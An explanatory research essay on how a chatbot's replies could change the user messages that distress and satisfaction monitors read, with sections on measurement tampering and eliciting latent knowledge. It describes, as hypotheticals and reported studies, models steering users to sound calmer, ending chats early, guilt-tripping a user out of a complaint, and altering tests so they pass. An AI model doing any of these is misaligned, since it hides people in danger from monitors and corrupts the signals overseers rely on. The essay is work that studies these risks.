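# Can a chatbot steer the user messages that its safety monitors read?

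## How could a model change what its monitor sees?

Some companies that offer AI chatbots also run a monitor, a second automated system that reads the conversations and looks for users in trouble. The monitor reports signs of trouble or acts on them, for instance by showing a helpline number. Monitors often rely on user-based signals, which are measures of what users write or click, such as expressed distress, thanks, complaints and ratings. But a user's messages are partly replies to the chatbot, or conversational model, so the model has some influence over the evidence that the monitor reads. Steering is any influence of the model on users' messages that changes a user-based signal, whether or not anyone intends it.

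Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that she has had a horrible week. If the model asks what happened, she writes that she lost her job, has not told her husband, and lies awake feeling worthless. If it instead says that bad weeks pass and that she is stronger than she thinks, then wishes her a good night, she writes "thanks" and closes the window. A monitor that reads only her messages finds distress in the first conversation and satisfaction in the second, although she has lost her job in both.

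The example is hypothetical. No known study follows the whole sequence in a deployed system, from a model's replies to changes in user messages to a monitor that fails to flag people in distress as a result. Researchers have measured separate parts of it, usually for other purposes, so connecting them requires inference.

### Classifiers, rewards and tests

Monitors often rely on a classifier, a program that sorts its inputs into categories. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a classifier that scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It is a small AI model, and when it finds such signs, a banner points the user to human help. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes alerts that can reach a friend or relative after human review, and acknowledges that an alert may not match exactly what the person is going through.

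*Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) uses a standard form of the task, in which a classifier takes in a text and returns the probability that it expresses suicidal ideation, meaning thoughts of ending one's life. The operator can then choose how high that probability must be before the system raises a flag. Recall is the share of real cases that a monitor flags, so if it flags 80 of 100 users who are in danger, its recall is 80%. A false alarm is a flag on someone who is not in danger. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Work is killing me today", a harmless figure of speech. Designers of suicide-risk classifiers care a great deal about recall, because low recall means missing people who are in danger.

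Reinforcement learning trains a model by giving its responses numerical scores, called rewards, and adjusting the model so that high-scoring kinds of response become more likely. The scores can reflect the judgement of experts or the reactions of ordinary users. An A/B test compares versions of a product by giving each version to a randomly chosen group of users, so that any difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce must come from the product. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports an A/B test that randomly assigned users of Meta's chatbot to one of three versions and counted the heart emojis that each version's replies received.

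### State, expression and reading

The woman's state is that she is out of work, sleepless and ashamed. Her expression is what she writes about it, and the monitor's reading is what it infers from her writing. The invented conversation changes her expression, and therefore the monitor's reading, without changing her state.

Research on emotion in text draws much the same distinction. For *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) collected 7,200 social media posts from 1,101 authors. They asked each author which emotions an event had caused and, separately, which emotions the post about it expressed. Outside readers then tried to work out the authors' answers for 1,440 of the posts. Bagdon and colleagues scored the readers with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision (the share of a reader's labels that are right). Individual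 readers scored 0.47 against the author's own label for the post and 0.57 against one another. Readers can therefore agree fairly well and still be wrong about the author. This matters for monitors because classifiers often learn from labels supplied by outside readers.

A monitor's distress reading may fall because the user feels better. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025) had 334 people talk with a GPT-4 chatbot about topics such as guilt or gratitude, while 193 others wrote journal entries on the same topics. The people who chatted reported more happiness afterwards than the journal writers, especially when the topic was sad. On negative topics, their messages also became more positive as the conversation went on, and a monitor that registered this as an improvement in mood would have been right. However, the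 happiness ratings covered only the moments after a chat of about five minutes, and Heffner and colleagues warn that a pull towards the positive might distract people from deeper therapeutic work.

The user may also write less without feeling any better. One respondent in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to AI in a mental health crisis, grew frustrated because the chatbot kept telling them to call a helpline. They never called, and went to sleep. In the study, 16% of respondents reported going to sleep after the exchange. The study treats this as a sign of de-escalation, which is reasonable where the alternative was self-injury. But a monitor that reads only the transcript cannot distinguish a user who felt relief from one who gave up, because the user stops writing in either case.

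A user may also describe the same distress in different words. *Two-Stage Voting* separates explicit statements of suicidal ideation from implicit ones such as "The world would be better off without me". A classifier that catches explicit statements may miss that sentence. If a model's replies led users to express themselves less directly, the monitor's reading could drop even though the users' distress had not changed.

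Finally, the classifier may misread a message even when the user's words stay the same. One reason is vocabulary. Mental health practitioners in Singapore told Tan and colleagues that some young people write "sewer slide" for suicide. Context matters too. The labelling guide in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of real conversations about mental health, counts "Sometimes I wish I wouldn't wake up" as suicidal ideation when indirect warning signs accompany it, and instructs annotators to look for patterns and cumulative weight. A model could therefore change how that sentence is classified by wrapping up the chat before the other signs appear, because the sentence may not count on its own. If the monitor also reads the model's side of the conversation, a breezy reply becomes part of the context as well.

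Classifiers can easily make such errors. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 people who had labelled the emotions in their own writing. Averaged across emotions, readers who shared the writer's age group, gender and race recovered 29% of the labels, and readers from other groups recovered 24%. Five language models, all since superseded, recovered 50%. Choosing among 28 labels is harder than spotting acute distress, so these figures do not predict the recall of a current monitor. They illustrate the more general problem that it is often unclear from a short text what its writer felt.

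Satisfaction readings can rise in the same ways. One user may write "thanks" because the advice solved the problem. Another still has the problem and writes "thanks" because that is how people answer a goodbye. Han and colleagues observed a similar habit in Meta's chatbot, where users often gave a heart to close a conversation on a warm note. A third user is annoyed, and the classifier labels a curt "thanks" as satisfaction. People also misread annoyance. In the customer-service chats of *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), outside annotators marked some messages as neutral even though their writers had reported annoyance.

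### How a model's replies shape what users write

A model can influence what users write through ordinary parts of conversation, beginning with the questions it asks. There is a human parallel in how clinicians ask patients about suicide. *How do healthcare professionals interview patients to assess suicide risk?* found that psychiatrists asked about suicidal thoughts with closed, yes-or-no questions, three-quarters of which invited patients to confirm that they were not feeling suicidal. Negative phrasing significantly biased patients towards answering no, and after a no, the psychiatrist moved on without assessing the risk further. *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments*, a study in one emergency department, reports that patients disclosed more when clinicians asked "Are you feeling suicidal?" than when the question contained words like "any" or "ever",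 and that open questions drew the richest answers.

It is an open question whether chatbot users respond to phrasing as hospital patients do. If they do, a model that asks "You're not thinking of hurting yourself, are you?" would probably get more denials. This would directly affect a monitor because, under the guide in *Beyond Simulations*, an explicit denial by a user who also has protective factors (circumstances that lower the risk) counts against a label of suicidal ideation.

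The chatbot's tone also matters. In Heffner and colleagues' experiment, the sentiment of the chatbot's previous message predicted the sentiment of the user's next one, and the user's messages predicted the chatbot's about as strongly. The chatbot's previous message accounted for 46% of the explained variation in users' sentiment on positive topics and 69% on negative topics, where a distress monitor most needs to read messages correctly. These are statistical associations within conversations, because the experiment didn't randomly vary the chatbot's tone. Users' tone also doesn't always become more positive. *Is AI mingling or bullying me?* (2025) traced exchanges with Comment Robert, a chatbot that replies to posts on the Chinese social network Weibo. Many gloomy posters sounded more positive after its replies, while some cheerful ones became angry or frustrated.

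The model can also end the conversation, so that whatever the user would have written next never reaches the monitor. *DIAL* (2025) lists "premature wrap-up" among chatbot failures, and one of its examples is closing a session immediately after the user has shared something vulnerable. Ending the conversation works even if the model has not changed the user's mood or way of speaking.

A chatbot could also influence user messages by suggesting replies. Many messaging services offer short "smart replies" that a person can send with a tap. According to *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, algorithmic responses made up 12% of all messages sent through Gmail as of 2017. If a chatbot displayed a button reading "I feel better now", some users who would otherwise have typed something sadder would presumably tap it. Suggestions may also affect the tone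 of what people write themselves. *Human 2.0?*, a review of research on AI and well-being, describes texting experiments in which negative suggested replies made the emotional tone of a conversation more negative, even when the analysis excluded the AI-generated text.

The slowest way is to change what the user believes or wants. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "social reward hacking" for an AI's use of social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that earn short-term reward, such as longer conversations or better ratings, at the cost of long-term well-being. A user who comes to see a serious problem as trivial has less to report, and one who comes to want company more than a solution will complain less when no solution arrives. In a survey of 202 American adults with recent mental health concerns,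 *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) found that 28% had turned to AI partly because they did not think their concern serious enough for professional help. If a model agreed with them, they would probably say less about the concern afterwards, leaving the monitor with less evidence of it.

Each of these methods can raise the distress users express as well as lower it. *Disclosure decisions* recounts an early experiment in which a computer offered a fact about itself before each question. For instance, it told people that it could run at 266 MHz but rarely got to use its full speed, then asked about their biggest disappointment in life. People disclosed more than when the computer only asked the questions. Later results are mixed. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites one chatbot whose disclosures about itself encouraged users to share deeper feelings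 over time, and another whose deep disclosures failed to create intimacy. When a model does draw people out, it looks worse on any measure that counts distressed messages as harm, even if its reply is more useful, as it was for the woman who lost her job.

### Users who hide distress and outsiders who attack classifiers

People also conceal distress deliberately. Varadarajan and colleagues asked their respondents why they had turned to AI instead of a person. The most common reason, selected by 62%, was not wanting to burden or worry someone, and 21% were afraid of what might happen if they told a professional. One of them had a husband with Alzheimer's and nobody to watch him during a hospital stay. These respondents kept things from other people but confided in a chatbot, so the percentages do not measure how many users hide distress from chatbots. Still, someone who is afraid to tell a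 professional would have reason to choose words carefully if a chatbot's monitor could alert others. This differs from steering, in which the model's replies lead the user to say less, and the user may not have wanted to hide anything. Deliberate concealment and steering can overlap, for example if a model mentions that certain words trigger an alert and users then avoid those words.

To attack a classifier, someone must know or suspect that it is there and write text to get past it, perhaps by misspelling a term it looks for. Security staff can search for such people and for the odd text they produce. Kirk and colleagues argue that developers can at least recognise and guard against direct threats from third parties, but that it is hard even to identify influence that neither side intended and that arises as a by-product of a long relationship between a person and an AI. The steered message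 in the invented conversation was a plain "thanks", so a search for suspicious text would have missed it.

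## Which safety monitors depend on what users write, and how accurate are they?

A polite "thanks" can mislead a monitor only if the monitor gives weight to the user's words. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make ChatGPT and Claude, have both described systems meant to detect users in distress. Neither company has published its systems, so the best evidence of what text these systems analyze is the wording of the companies' descriptions, which varies from one document to the next.

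### The monitors in ChatGPT and Claude

OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) describes a router, a program that uses "the conversation context" to choose between fast chat models and slower reasoning models, which work through a problem before replying. In September 2025 OpenAI announced that it would soon send some conversations to a reasoning model when its system detected signs of acute distress, whichever model the user had selected, because reasoning models had followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests. By late October, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models.

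The phrase "conversation context" suggests that the router reads more than the latest message, but OpenAI does not say whether the distress detector also reads the model's replies. If the detector misses the distress, the conversation may stay with the faster model, whose replies then influence the messages the router reads next.

Trusted Contact, the alert feature for adults, lets a user nominate someone to be notified. Automated monitoring then looks for signs that the user "may be talking about self-harm", as OpenAI puts it, in a way that indicates a serious safety concern. If it finds any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with that person. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the case, ideally within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short notice that leaves out what the user wrote. The reviewers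 see only flagged cases, so they can stop false alarms but can't help users whom the automated monitoring missed. Because users learn about the possible alert before the review, they may word later messages more carefully.

A simpler OpenAI feature is the small "Help is available" message that links to a helpline. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the message can be triggered by what the user types or by pages the user views in the company's Atlas browser. This is the only one of OpenAI's monitors whose description names the user's own typing as the input.

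Since May 2026, ChatGPT has also carried some information from one conversation to the next. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a model trained for safety reasoning writes "safety summaries", which are short factual notes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT uses a note only when it is relevant to a serious safety concern, and OpenAI keeps it for a limited time. The notes may change how ChatGPT interprets a request that looks harmless alone. In more than 4,000 evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factuality. But if a user left out the most serious details, even an accurate note about the conversation would omit them.

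Anthropic's classifier, which triggers the crisis banner in Claude, scans "the content of active conversations", according to the company's 2025 account. This appears to include Claude's messages as well as the user's. Anthropic's published protocol on suicide and self-harm focuses on users, describing systems that identify when "users may be expressing thoughts related to suicide or self-harm". The two descriptions are compatible, since a classifier can use the whole conversation to assess the user's messages. Such a classifier could in principle detect that Claude had closed a painful subject too quickly, but Anthropic does not say whether the classifier gives Claude's replies any weight.

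This classifier also flags fiction about suicide and requests for help with someone else's crisis, so a flag doesn't necessarily mean that the user is in distress. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* says that the banner comes from a detection system separate from Claude, and that the company would rather offer support nobody needs than miss someone who could use it. After the banner appears, it doesn't appear again for about two hours.

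Other companies disclose less. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026) compared the public policies of six AI companies as of February 2026. Most offered crisis resources, but the companies were less consistent in documenting how they detect a crisis. Under Google's policy for Gemini, if the user's prompt seems likely to concern suicide or self-harm, Gemini points to crisis resources and does not continue the conversation. Meta supplies developers with Llama Guard, a safety classifier with a category for suicide and self-harm, and lets them decide whether to switch it on.

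### How many users appear to be in distress

Companies can also add up readings to estimate how common distress is among their users. OpenAI published estimates for ChatGPT in October 2025:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

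The middle row mixes two definitions. The share of users counts only people whose conversations contain explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal ideation. The 0.15% may therefore leave out people who only hint at suicide. The categories also overlap, so adding the rows would count some people twice.

These small percentages represent many people because ChatGPT has so many users. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reports more than 900 million weekly users but gives no newer rates. If the October rate of 0.15% still held, it would amount to about 1.35 million people a week.

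OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as it refines its definitions and methods, and as "our user population's behavior changes". ChatGPT's own replies could change that behaviour. The same announcement describes a model update that, by OpenAI's estimate, made undesired replies 65% to 80% less frequent in these areas. If the share of users with explicit suicidal indicators had dropped the following month, the percentage alone could not have shown whether more users were getting help or more were saying less about suicidal thoughts.

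OpenAI also points to a trade-off between precision and recall. To catch a useful share of the real cases, it must accept some false alarms, which can outnumber the real cases when those are rare. For example, if 15 of every 10,000 users are in danger, a classifier that catches all 15 but wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag about 115 people, nearly eight times the number in danger. OpenAI gives no precision or recall for its estimates and does not explain how it corrected for false alarms, if it did.

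### What California requires operators to report

California requires some of this monitoring by law. *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) applies to companion chatbots, which it defines as systems that give adaptive, human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. It exempts bots used only for customer service and some similar purposes. Because the definition depends on what a system can do, it may cover general assistants as well as apps sold as companions.

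An operator must have a protocol for preventing its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users to a crisis service if they express suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm. The duty to refer therefore depends on what users express, and the wording does not cover a suicidal user who does not show it.

Starting on 1 July 2027, operators must report annually to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must describe their protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal ideation, but the only number they must supply is how many referral notices they issued in the previous calendar year. The law also requires them to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" but doesn't define those methods. The report may include only the items listed in the law, and the detector's recall and precision are not among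 them.

According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have required operators to report how many times they detected suicidal ideation and how many times the chatbot itself brought up the subject, and to undergo regular audits by an independent third party. The enacted law includes none of these requirements. The count of times the chatbot raised suicide would have been the only required figure about the chatbot's side of the conversation.

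The surviving figure depends on what users write and on several decisions by the operator. A user has to write something the detector recognises, and the product then has to display a banner. Under a rule like Anthropic's, a person who wrote about suicide five times in one hour would see one banner, and so would a novelist working on a suicide scene. If operators count every banner, two companies with equally troubled users could report very different totals. A company's total could also fall from one year to the next because its users were doing better, they wrote less openly, or the company had changed how often the banner may appear.

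### How well current models recognise distress

OpenAI and Anthropic do not give recall or precision for their monitors in the documents that describe them. They do publish how well their chatbots reply. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Opus 4.5, one of its newest models in late 2025, responded appropriately to 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk, but in only 86% of longer scenarios about suicide and self-harm. Those tests do not measure the accuracy of the classifier behind the banner, which is a different and smaller model.

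Independent tests have the same limitation, although they cover more systems. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' messages and set the criteria for a good reply, and a panel of three AI models judged whether each reply met them. On the criteria for recognising the crisis, the median model scored 82.5% and the best scored 93.3%. Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, scored 20.2%.

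These scores differ from recall, though the two are related, because a model could detect the danger and still lose marks if its reply didn't show that it had. The clinicians who checked the scoring agreed with one another on only 75.1% of the recognition criteria, the lowest agreement for any of the seven skills tested. They had no common rule on whether a reply must name the distress or may show recognition indirectly. OpenAI had a similar difficulty, with experts agreeing 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

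Even when models met every criterion for recognising a crisis, they missed at least one recommended step towards outside help in 35.3% of conversations, although most of those replies offered some way to reach a person. A monitor that automatically shows a banner when it detects a crisis avoids part of this problem, because the banner does not depend on what the chatbot writes.

One result in DistressBench comes closer to testing a deployed monitor. Rein and colleagues tested a service that sometimes returned no reply, which they attribute to a safety filter. The filter blocked 34.2% of conversations in which the user's distress escalated but only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. It seems to have reacted to agitation and let calmly worded plans through. If a chatbot led users to write more calmly, a filter like this could stop flagging them while they were still in danger.

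The user messages in DistressBench are fixed in advance, and even the multi-turn conversations usually have only three of them. The simulated user's next message is the same whether the model has been attentive or dismissive. The scores therefore measure how well models recognise distress when they cannot influence how the user expresses it.

Indirect signs of suicide risk remain harder for chatbots to handle than explicit ones. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports on more than 50,000 conversations simulated by the nonprofit Transluce. The leading models were far less likely than earlier versions to encourage suicide explicitly, but most still too readily helped with tasks such as writing farewell notes when the user's distress should have been apparent. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that chatbots generally handled explicit risk better than less clear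 cases in 300 role plays about suicide that clinicians designed for the company Mpathic.

### Reading satisfaction from users' messages

Developers also search users' messages for signs that a reply pleased or annoyed them, partly because few people click on ratings. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied 372 developers who used a coding assistant inside Google. Over nine weeks the developers gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns. Automated sentiment analysis of their messages found a positive or negative signal in about 8%. (Cursor, which makes a coding tool, tracks dissatisfied follow-up messages in a similar way.)

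Nam and colleagues treated each message as a possible comment on the reply before it, and had a language model grade its tone on a five-point scale. The model often labelled pasted error messages as negative, so they added a step that separated the developer's own words from the error log. The resulting labels matched human judgement on 75% of sampled turns. The human judges were two of the researchers, so this figure measures agreement with outside readers, not with the developers. Developers with more positive scores were slightly more likely to keep using the tool (a correlation of 0.15). About a third of the conversations contained only one user message and so produced no score.

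Finding feedback in everyday chatbot conversations is harder still. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) used GPT-4o-mini, which newer models have since surpassed, to pick out messages in which users reacted to a previous reply. In short excerpts that always ended with such a message, it found 69.2% of them. In whole conversations, it found only 35.9%, and only 61.1% of the messages it picked out were feedback.

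Liu and colleagues also found that users sometimes praised a model for complying with a request it should have refused. The classifier may then correctly detect that the user is pleased, but the developer would be wrong to treat that as evidence of a good reply.

These studies mostly relied on outside readers to judge what a message conveyed. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used reports from the users themselves, who had gone through their own ChatGPT conversations and marked the replies that dissatisfied them. Saito and colleagues tested whether a program could pick out the messages that users wrote right after those replies. The English data contained 824 user messages from 107 conversations, and 17.8% of the messages followed a dissatisfying reply.

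They scored each method by AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. A strict threshold for raising a flag usually produces few false alarms but misses many real cases, and a loose one does the opposite. The curve plots precision (the share of flags that are right) against recall (the share of real cases that are flagged) at every threshold, so the area under it can be used to compare detectors without choosing a threshold. A perfect detector scores 100%. One that guesses at random scores about 17.8% here, because 17.8% of its flags will be right at any threshold. The area can be read as average precision across all levels of recall, so a score of 33% means that about one flag in three is right on average.

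The table gives the AUPRC, in per cent, for three of the twelve methods that Saito and colleagues tried. They trained BERT-small, a small language model, on part of the data, and gave GPT-5.1 instructions but no examples. The anomaly detector looks for messages unlike the others.

| Method | Chatbot's reply only | User's message only | Reply and message | User's previous and current messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
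| BERT-small | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| Anomaly detector | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

The best result, 33.2%, is about 15 points above chance, so users' messages contain some evidence of dissatisfaction, but much too little for a developer to trust an individual reading. BERT-small did almost as well from the chatbot's reply alone, without seeing how the user reacted. GPT-5.1 did worse when it saw the reply as well as the message, and it seems to have mistaken an ordinary change of subject for annoyance in one case that Saito and colleagues examined. The anomaly detector improved most when it could compare the user's message with the previous one, which suggests that a change in how someone writes can reveal dissatisfaction that a single message doesn't show.

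The sample is small, and some scores varied by several points depending on how Saito and colleagues divided the data. In even smaller samples of Polish, Spanish and Japanese, including the previous message did not consistently help. The methods also make different errors. One user asked for "10 more" ideas, was dissatisfied with the reply, and then wrote "5 more". Anomaly detection gave the second message a low score because it was so similar to the first. Binary classification, which sorts messages directly into dissatisfied and not dissatisfied, correctly classified it as dissatisfied.

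### From a reading to a person

Some measures are designed to score only the sentiment users express. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) compared the tone of users' first three messages with that of their last three, and found that supportive conversations typically ended slightly more positively than they began. The researchers instructed the grading model to ignore the subject and judge only the expressed sentiment, so "I feel such peace thinking about death" would count as positive. This rule is defensible for research on how people express themselves, which is how Anthropic presents the work, but a distress monitor that followed it would score a possible warning sign as positive.

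A monitor that understood every sentence would still lack much of what clinicians use to judge risk. Saltz and Leibowicz explain that clinicians consider a person's words together with circumstances such as isolation, recent losses and access to lethal means. Past behaviour, especially earlier attempts and self-harm, is the strongest predictor, but most AI systems have no access to it. People also move towards crisis and back, sometimes within one conversation.

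Even with this fuller picture, clinicians cannot predict suicide reliably. Saltz and Leibowicz quote an estimate by Robert Litman, co-founder of the first suicide prevention centre, that only three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. People assessed as low-risk may also act soon afterwards on suicidal thoughts they never expressed.

A flag is evidence that a conversation resembles others that people have labelled as worrying. That is enough to justify showing a helpline number, which does little harm if the flag is wrong. Contacting a relative because of a mistaken flag can do more harm, so it makes sense for OpenAI to have a person review the flag first. The absence of a flag is weaker evidence, because the user may be well, may be keeping quiet, or may have written something the classifier missed.

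An inaccurate monitor can still help track changes over time. If it misses 40% of distressed users every month, its count is too low, but a fall in the count may still reflect a real fall in distress. That inference holds only while the monitor keeps missing about the same share. A new version of the chatbot could alter that share by changing how openly users write, even if the monitor is unchanged.

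## When does a fall in expressed distress count as measurement tampering?

A chatbot that leads users to write less about their troubles can improve a monitor's readings without helping anyone. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) defines measurement tampering as an AI system manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result instead of achieving it. One of the paper's examples is a coding model that is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests, and alters the tests so they always pass.

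By this definition, a fall in expressed distress is tampering only if the outcome the monitor is meant to track has not improved. The paper's glossary also requires that the system tamper purposefully and that the measurements be so robust that they could not all fail at once by chance.

The answer therefore depends largely on what the monitor is for. A reply that calms people achieves the outcome if the monitor exists to find those who feel frightened. But if the monitor exists to find people in danger, a reply can calm someone without reducing the danger. People can sound calm while in serious danger, and Rein and colleagues' filter missed most suicide plans that were calmly worded.

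### The diamond and the camera

The problem goes back to a thought experiment in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. It considers many possible sequences of actions, predicts what a camera will show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences keep the diamond safe. Others replace it with a fake or interfere with the camera, and the video looks just as good. To predict the doctored video correctly, the system must have worked out internally that the interference would happen. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training a model to report such information honestly.

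An obvious method is to train the model to answer questions about simple cases, where people know the truth, and hope that it stays honest in hard ones. Christiano and colleagues explain that this could fail because training might produce either a "direct translator", which answers from the model's own picture of events, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers in the simple cases, so the training data cannot favour the translator. If people mislabel some of those cases, the data favour the simulator, because it copies their mistakes.

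Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it gives the value that the AI considers most probable, even if that value is wrong. They also assume a "robustly capable" AI, one that does as well as possible on its training objective however conditions change. If the evaluator's mistakes during training follow a learnable pattern, every such AI gives the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. The same may happen even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, provided that it would make them elsewhere and the training method doesn't favour some robustly capable AIs over others. Feedback on behaviour alone therefore cannot guarantee honesty. The theorems don't show how often training would go wrong, and they don't rule out methods that also examine a model's internal workings.

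The result about learnable mistakes is relevant to distress because the outside readers who label messages for classifiers often misjudge what the writers meant. If these errors follow a pattern, a system that gets very good at matching the labels will learn what a reader would conclude from a message. It would then repeat the reader's mistake when asked whether the user is all right.

### How researchers test for tampering

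Roger and colleagues built four datasets in which measurements can mislead. Each example contains a text, several yes-or-no measurements and a true outcome. The measurements always match the outcome in the trusted examples but may not in the untrusted ones, for which the detection method is never given the true outcome. When every measurement is positive, the example is a real positive if the outcome occurred and a fake positive if it did not. The task is to tell the two apart.

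| Dataset | True outcome | Measurements | Source of fake positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A diamond is still in a simulated vault after a short program runs | The vault's greatest shine, its greatest hardness, and its printed contents | The program adds decoys or rewrites the functions that describe the vault |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story earns a required profit | An auditor's visit to the bank's website, call to the bank, and analysis of transactions | The AI fakes the evidence |
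| Text properties | A text meets a particular condition | Whether an edited version contains positive emotion, predictions and a film reference | Other conditions trigger similar edits |
| Function correctness | A piece of code is correct | The results of five to ten tests | Wrong code happens to pass every test |

In most of the detection methods, the researchers train a language model to predict the measurements, then fit a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. "Probing for evidence of tampering" trains the probe to recognise examples whose measurements disagree. If the vault seems hard enough to hold a diamond but the printout lists none, something may have interfered, and the probe might recognise similar interference where it falsified every measurement. "Dirtiness probing" uses a probe to detect signs that a positive example differs from the trusted positives.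 A third method erases the information about whether all the measurements are positive and trains a probe on what is left, which the researchers hope will track the truth.

The score is the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen real positive above a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing scores 50%. On the diamond data, four methods beat the simple baselines, though the paper is inconsistent about how close they came to the ceiling, a probe trained on the true outcomes. Probing for evidence of tampering did best on the stories. It also beat the baselines on text properties but stayed well below the ceiling. On function correctness, no method beat the simple baselines. Roger and colleagues point out that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the text properties and function correctness datasets, which may be why the methods struggled there.

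These results are now mostly of historical interest because the models were tiny by current standards (350 million to 7 billion parameters) and people had written the rules that produced the tampering. No AI had learned to tamper or tried to avoid detection.

Later work on latent knowledge has used models that hide something on purpose. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) tests whether various methods can extract a secret word from a model, and counts a success if at least one of ten guesses is right. *MechELK* (2026) includes factual questions for models that have learned to answer wrongly while retaining the right answer. Researchers can check the results of both tests because they already know the word or the fact, but there is usually no such answer key for a user's feelings.

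### When the sensor is a person

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) discusses "feedback tampering", in which an AI gets a user to give feedback that raises the AI's reward without benefiting the user. This is close to what Kirk and colleagues call social reward hacking. When a monitor reads user messages, the sensor is also a person, though the monitor's readings need not feed into any reward.

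A model can change that person's report by changing what she says, notices, believes or feels. If it changes only what she says, notices or believes, it alters the report but leaves the problem alone, much as a thief who tampers with a camera changes the footage but not the diamond's location. But if it makes her feel calmer, it has changed part of the state that the monitor measures.

Several assumptions behind the tampering benchmarks don't hold for user messages. Two cameras can disagree if someone hacks only one of them, and the best-performing probe learned from such disagreements. But a user's tone, thanks, complaints and ratings all come from the same person, so a single cheerful goodbye can improve them all at once. The inconsistency that would reveal tampering may then never appear. These signals can also all be wrong by accident, which the stricter definition rules out.

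In Roger and colleagues' data, a good outcome almost always produces good measurements. This link is less reliable with people, because a helpful reply can lead them to write sadder messages.

Trusted examples are also hard to get. For the vault, researchers could use only simple programs whose effects they understood. A developer building an equivalent set for distress would need conversations in which someone had independently established the user's state, for instance through a clinical interview. Saito and colleagues asked users directly, which helps, but the answers come from the same people the chatbot has been influencing.

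It is also unclear whether the model has any knowledge of the user's feelings to elicit. A system that predicts a doctored video must take account of the doctoring, but a chatbot could predict "thanks" after a goodbye from ordinary politeness, without estimating how the user feels. In that case, even an answer that is honest in Friedl and colleagues' sense would be only a best guess from little evidence.

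Finally, the replies under suspicion can themselves change the user's state during the conversation. For the vault, the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes finding the "normal reason" why the diamond appears on camera in cases without tampering, then checking whether that reason still holds in a new case. If a robber swaps in a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same but the reason for it changes. For users, the equivalent would be to ask whether distress fell for the same reasons it falls when people receive real help. But people calm down for many ordinary reasons, including a solved problem, a sympathetic listener, a distraction or a night's sleep, and some of these operate in both good and bad care.

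### Where care ends

Developers want chatbots to calm frightened users, and calmer users write fewer distressed messages, so a definition of tampering that covered every fall in expressed distress would include good care. Four invented episodes involving the woman who lost her job help show which falls should count.

In the first episode, de-escalation, she writes in a panic at night, and the model asks whether she is safe, takes the fear seriously and helps her plan what to tell her husband. In the second, cheerful deflection, the model replies that bad weeks pass and says good night. In the third, the model discourages a complaint. When she writes that its advice lost her an interview, it might say that it was only trying to help and that her criticism is hurtful, until she apologises and drops the subject. In the last, which takes months, she comes to expect only sympathy from the model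 and stops mentioning debts that she would once have asked about.

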